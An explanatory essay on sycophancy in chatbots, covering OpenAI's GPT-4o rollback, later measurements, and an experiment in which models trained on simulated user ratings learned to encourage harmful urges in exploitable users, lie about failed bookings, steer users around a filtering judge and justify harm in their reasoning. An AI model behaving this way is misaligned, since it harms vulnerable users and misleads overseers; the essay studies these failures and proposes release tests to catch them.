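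The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also increased the flattery in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

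OpenAI therefore did not blame the ratings alone, and it did not describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler explanation, that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.30 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.12 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.18 with any one change and by 0.06 with any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.06. A developer who tested each change only separately would miss this reversal.

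OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

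The A/B test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that users enjoyed. Meta's A/B test revealed a problem with version 12 of its character model because people used that version less.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticizes OpenAI for going ahead even though its published rules prohibited sycophancy in its models. The criticism is fair because a company that writes such a rule can also test whether a new model follows it.

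### What OpenAI measured afterwards

OpenAI promised that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release even if the A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and considered sycophancy a problem for the whole industry.

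In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* described a more direct remedy. The company had the model answer conversations that resembled real traffic, scored the answers for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast version gave sycophantic replies less often than the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users.

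These large improvements suggest that a developer can reduce flattery by measuring it and training against it. But the figures may be too favourable if the grader that supplied the training reward also scored the tests. OpenAI also gave no starting rate for the A/B comparison. It split users only into free and paid, so a small group could have fared much worse than the average.

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. It built these tests, like its Challenging Prompts, from cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also estimated how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content in traffic resembling normal use. OpenAI says a later model, GPT-6 Astra, answered challenging requests from real users more safely than its predecessor. A model could improve on such tests of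 unsafe requests and still flatter users more.

OpenAI's deployment simulations, which use a new model to replay recent conversations, come closer to measuring harm in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour this way, including encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, but not sycophancy in general.

| Rate per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
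|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

In both cases the simulation predicted a slight improvement, but the behaviour became more common. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation, while emotional reliance can build up over many replies. Early trials that regenerated several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Even so, a developer shouldn't rely on this method alone to rule out either harm.

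### An experiment with simulated users

Several months before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Another model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

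| Setting | What happens | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket or a room, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not hearing about the failure | To lie about it, or talk the user out of the booking |
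| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good first experience of it, which improves later ratings | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user asks about a divisive subject | Agreement | To agree with even extreme opinions |

A language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers calculated the average rating it would give,

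r = Σ k · P(k)

where P(k) is the probability it assigned to rating k. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then trained the model on these labels with KTO. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

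Not all real people who seek help would reward such an answer, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, only some of whom rated harmful encouragement highly. The model received notes about each user, which described these exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give the other 98% proper advice.

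The model learned to target exploitable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a version where half the users were exploitable, the only clue was that those users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the original notes. In another version, the opening messages gave no clue, so the model had to work out the type of user from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

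### Why training singles out a small group

Suppose a harmful answer raises the reward by g with an exploitable user and lowers it by ℓ with anyone else. If p is the probability that a particular user is exploitable, given everything the model can see, the harmful answer changes the expected reward by

p · g − (1 − p) · ℓ

This is positive when p is greater than ℓ / (g + ℓ). If g and ℓ are equal, the harmful answer increases expected reward when p is above one half. A model that could not distinguish the 2% of its users who were exploitable from the rest would therefore get the most reward by behaving well with everyone.

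A single clue can change that. Suppose 90% of exploitable users mention that they trust the chatbot more than themselves, and 1% of other users do too. Among people who mention it, the share who are exploitable is

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.65

Training then rewards harmful answers to people who mention this trust and good answers to everyone else. Training strengthens whatever pattern received higher ratings, so the model can learn this behavior without calculating any of it or intending to manipulate anyone.

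### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. The other checks whether the model's feedback on a poem, argument or solution becomes more positive when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model, even when every simulated user had been exploitable. When only 2% of the simulated users had been exploitable, any difference in scores disappeared.

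The quiz questions and poems contained nothing like a lonely person's account of a gambling habit, or a note that the person does whatever the chatbot suggests, so nothing in them would trigger different behavior from the model. Even if a test includes a few cases with such clues, averaging their results with those of many cases without them could hide the problem.

The harm also spread beyond the training situations. A model trained only in the advice setting also lied consistently about failed bookings. The researchers recommend inspecting the model's answers to the kinds of conversation used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

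Reading the model's reasoning was of limited help. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer who looked only for hostile intentions would have found very few.

### Two remedies that worked poorly

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model's harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. But its scores on the public tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

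The second approach was to have GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general question about harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected answers as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed much of this steering, even though it could see the failed tool calls and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

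In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. If users reward slightly more encouragement of a bad habit each time, every training example can pass the filter and the trained model can still encourage the habit more than any of them does.

### How far the results apply to real users

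No real person gave any of the ratings, which is the most obvious objection. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly training on real people in these situations would be expensive and could be unethical. They add that only a small minority of real users would need to reward harmful answers for the problem to arise. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real people, though in less dangerous situations.

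The models were also small. The researchers found the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, but even the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is much smaller than the leading chatbots. More capable models might recognize the harm and avoid it, or they might be better at identifying users they can exploit.

The researchers also chose situations where they expected trouble. Their booking tool always failed, and simulated users who tried something harmful had a good experience. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and say they wanted to show that manipulation can arise in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does.

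Another difference, which seems to me at least as important, is that companies normally reward accuracy and safety alongside user approval. OpenAI believed that its main reward had been limiting sycophancy until the update weakened that reward's influence. Mixing in safety examples only partly replaces a second reward that scores the same answers, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of giving user ratings a modest weight.

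Evidence from real users supports the assumption that some people reward answers that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for those that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgments or important personal decisions to the model. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of these three outcomes.

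In a separate set of user-rated chats, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-ups at a higher rate than the baseline. The share of such chats also appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. They also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

This doesn't show that Claude learned to target vulnerable people, or that training on ratings caused the risky answers. In the closest live test of such training, by Han and colleagues at Meta, the model learned to say needless goodbyes. Their result confirms that training on real ratings can teach a bad habit, though a much milder one than encouraging theft.

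### When the average improves and a small group suffers

Suppose a developer compares an old model with a new one on held-out chats. Reviewers count cases of harmful agreement, meaning replies that encourage a belief or plan likely to hurt the user. Two percent of the users trust the chatbot's judgment more than their own.

| Users | Harmful agreement, old model | Harmful agreement, new model | Satisfied, old model | Satisfied, new model |
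|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (98%) | 3% | 2% | 70% | 72% |
| Very trusting (2%) | 5% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| All | 3.04% | 2.76% | 70% | 72.4% |

On average, the new model gives fewer harmful replies and satisfies users more. In a million chats spread evenly among users, harmful replies fall from 30,400 to 27,600 overall, but rise from 1,000 to 8,000 among the very trusting users. Satisfaction also rises most among these users, even though they suffer most, so looking at their ratings would make the new model seem even better.

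A random sample of 1,000 chats would include only about 20 from the very trusting users, too few for a reliable rate. The developer should collect more of these chats, perhaps 500, and weight them by their actual share of use when computing the overall average. With 500 chats, the margin of error on the 40% figure is about four percentage points.

### Choosing the groups and the conversations

Sharma and colleagues measured four factors that are a good starting point for dividing users: distress, emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and a tendency to treat it as an authority. The risk of harm mostly rose with each. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300, so finding 500 examples would mean searching about 150,000. The developer should also compare results across languages, topics and conversation lengths.

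A model may still respond to a clue that nobody thought of, like the favourite colour in the experiment. Testers can look for this by changing one detail of a chat and comparing the answers. Suppose the tenant with the disputed deposit asks whether to go to the landlord's house at night and demand the money. One version ends, "I've asked a few friends as well," and the other ends, "You're the only one I trust." If the new model encourages the visit only in the second version, it is treating a trusting user worse. Testers would need to repeat this with many chats and details, and include any stored memories that the live model would see.

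They can also search for groups in which the new model's harmful answers cluster. If they examine 100 groups in which nothing has changed, about five will look significantly different by chance at the usual 5% level. They should therefore check each apparent cluster with fresh chats.

Real conversations also have an advantage over invented tests because a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests, the model labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated deployments as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional test material.

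Outside researchers and small companies can use public chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain that governments and independent researchers also need realistic tests. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44 when it used WildChat, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to find some common faults, but probably not to estimate harm in a 2% group.

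Testers also need to hold long conversations with the new model from the beginning, using simulated users or volunteers who know they are taking part in a test. Regenerating one answer in an old chat can miss problems that develop over several replies, because the earlier replies came from the old model. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that distorted people's beliefs usually became worse as they went on.

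### Comparing users' ratings with other evidence

Paid annotators should judge answers from each group. If users in one group become more satisfied while annotators think the answers have become worse, the developer should investigate before release. Annotators are useful here because the model usually has no information about them, so it can't tailor its flattery to each one. They need to see the whole record, including failed tool calls, so that they can catch errors the user can't discover until later, such as being told that a hotel room is booked when the booking failed.

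Later outcomes can expose such lies. The developer can check whether the booking exists and use follow-up surveys to learn how advice turned out. Asking people how they feel is not enough, because in the Claude conversations most users who had acted on false beliefs still held them, although some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that the model had written. These checks take weeks, so the developer could begin them with volunteers while other tests continue.

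Experts should read the old and new answers side by side, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. They should record their concerns before they see any A/B results. Specific questions would help, such as whether the model would have given the opposite opinion to someone who believed the opposite. The experts also need a way to report that something feels wrong even if they can't yet explain it, since that kind of report was the one warning OpenAI had.

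### Thresholds that can block a release

The developer should decide what would block a release before seeing the results. For each group, let h_old and h_new be the rates of harmful agreement in n chats, and let δ be the largest increase the developer is willing to risk. The release fails if

h_new − h_old + 1.96 · √( [ h_new(1 − h_new) + h_old(1 − h_old) ] / n ) > δ

The left side is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the increase, so a small sample can't pass just because its result is uncertain. With 500 chats per model and δ set at five percentage points, the left side for the very trusting users in the example is 35 + 4.7, or 39.7 points, and the release fails easily. A new model whose true rate stayed at 5% would pass about 95% of the time. The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but testing both models on the same chats would usually make the comparison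 more precise.

Five points is far too much to allow for the worst harms, such as encouraging suicide or violence. One confirmed case of these should stop the release until the developer understands it. Even if 500 chats contain none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

There should also be a rule for when expert concerns delay a release. If, say, three of ten expert readers independently report the same problem, the release could wait until someone has built a test for it. Such a rule might have given OpenAI time to find out whether the GPT-4o update was sycophantic. Without one, people have to weigh a vague worry against good numbers when the model is otherwise ready to release.

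Even if a model passes, the developer should release it in stages and keep the old version ready to restore. On a service with 500 million weekly users, a release to 1% of them would include about 100,000 people from a group that makes up 2% of users. The developer could measure what happens to them before the new model reaches the group's other 9.9 million members.
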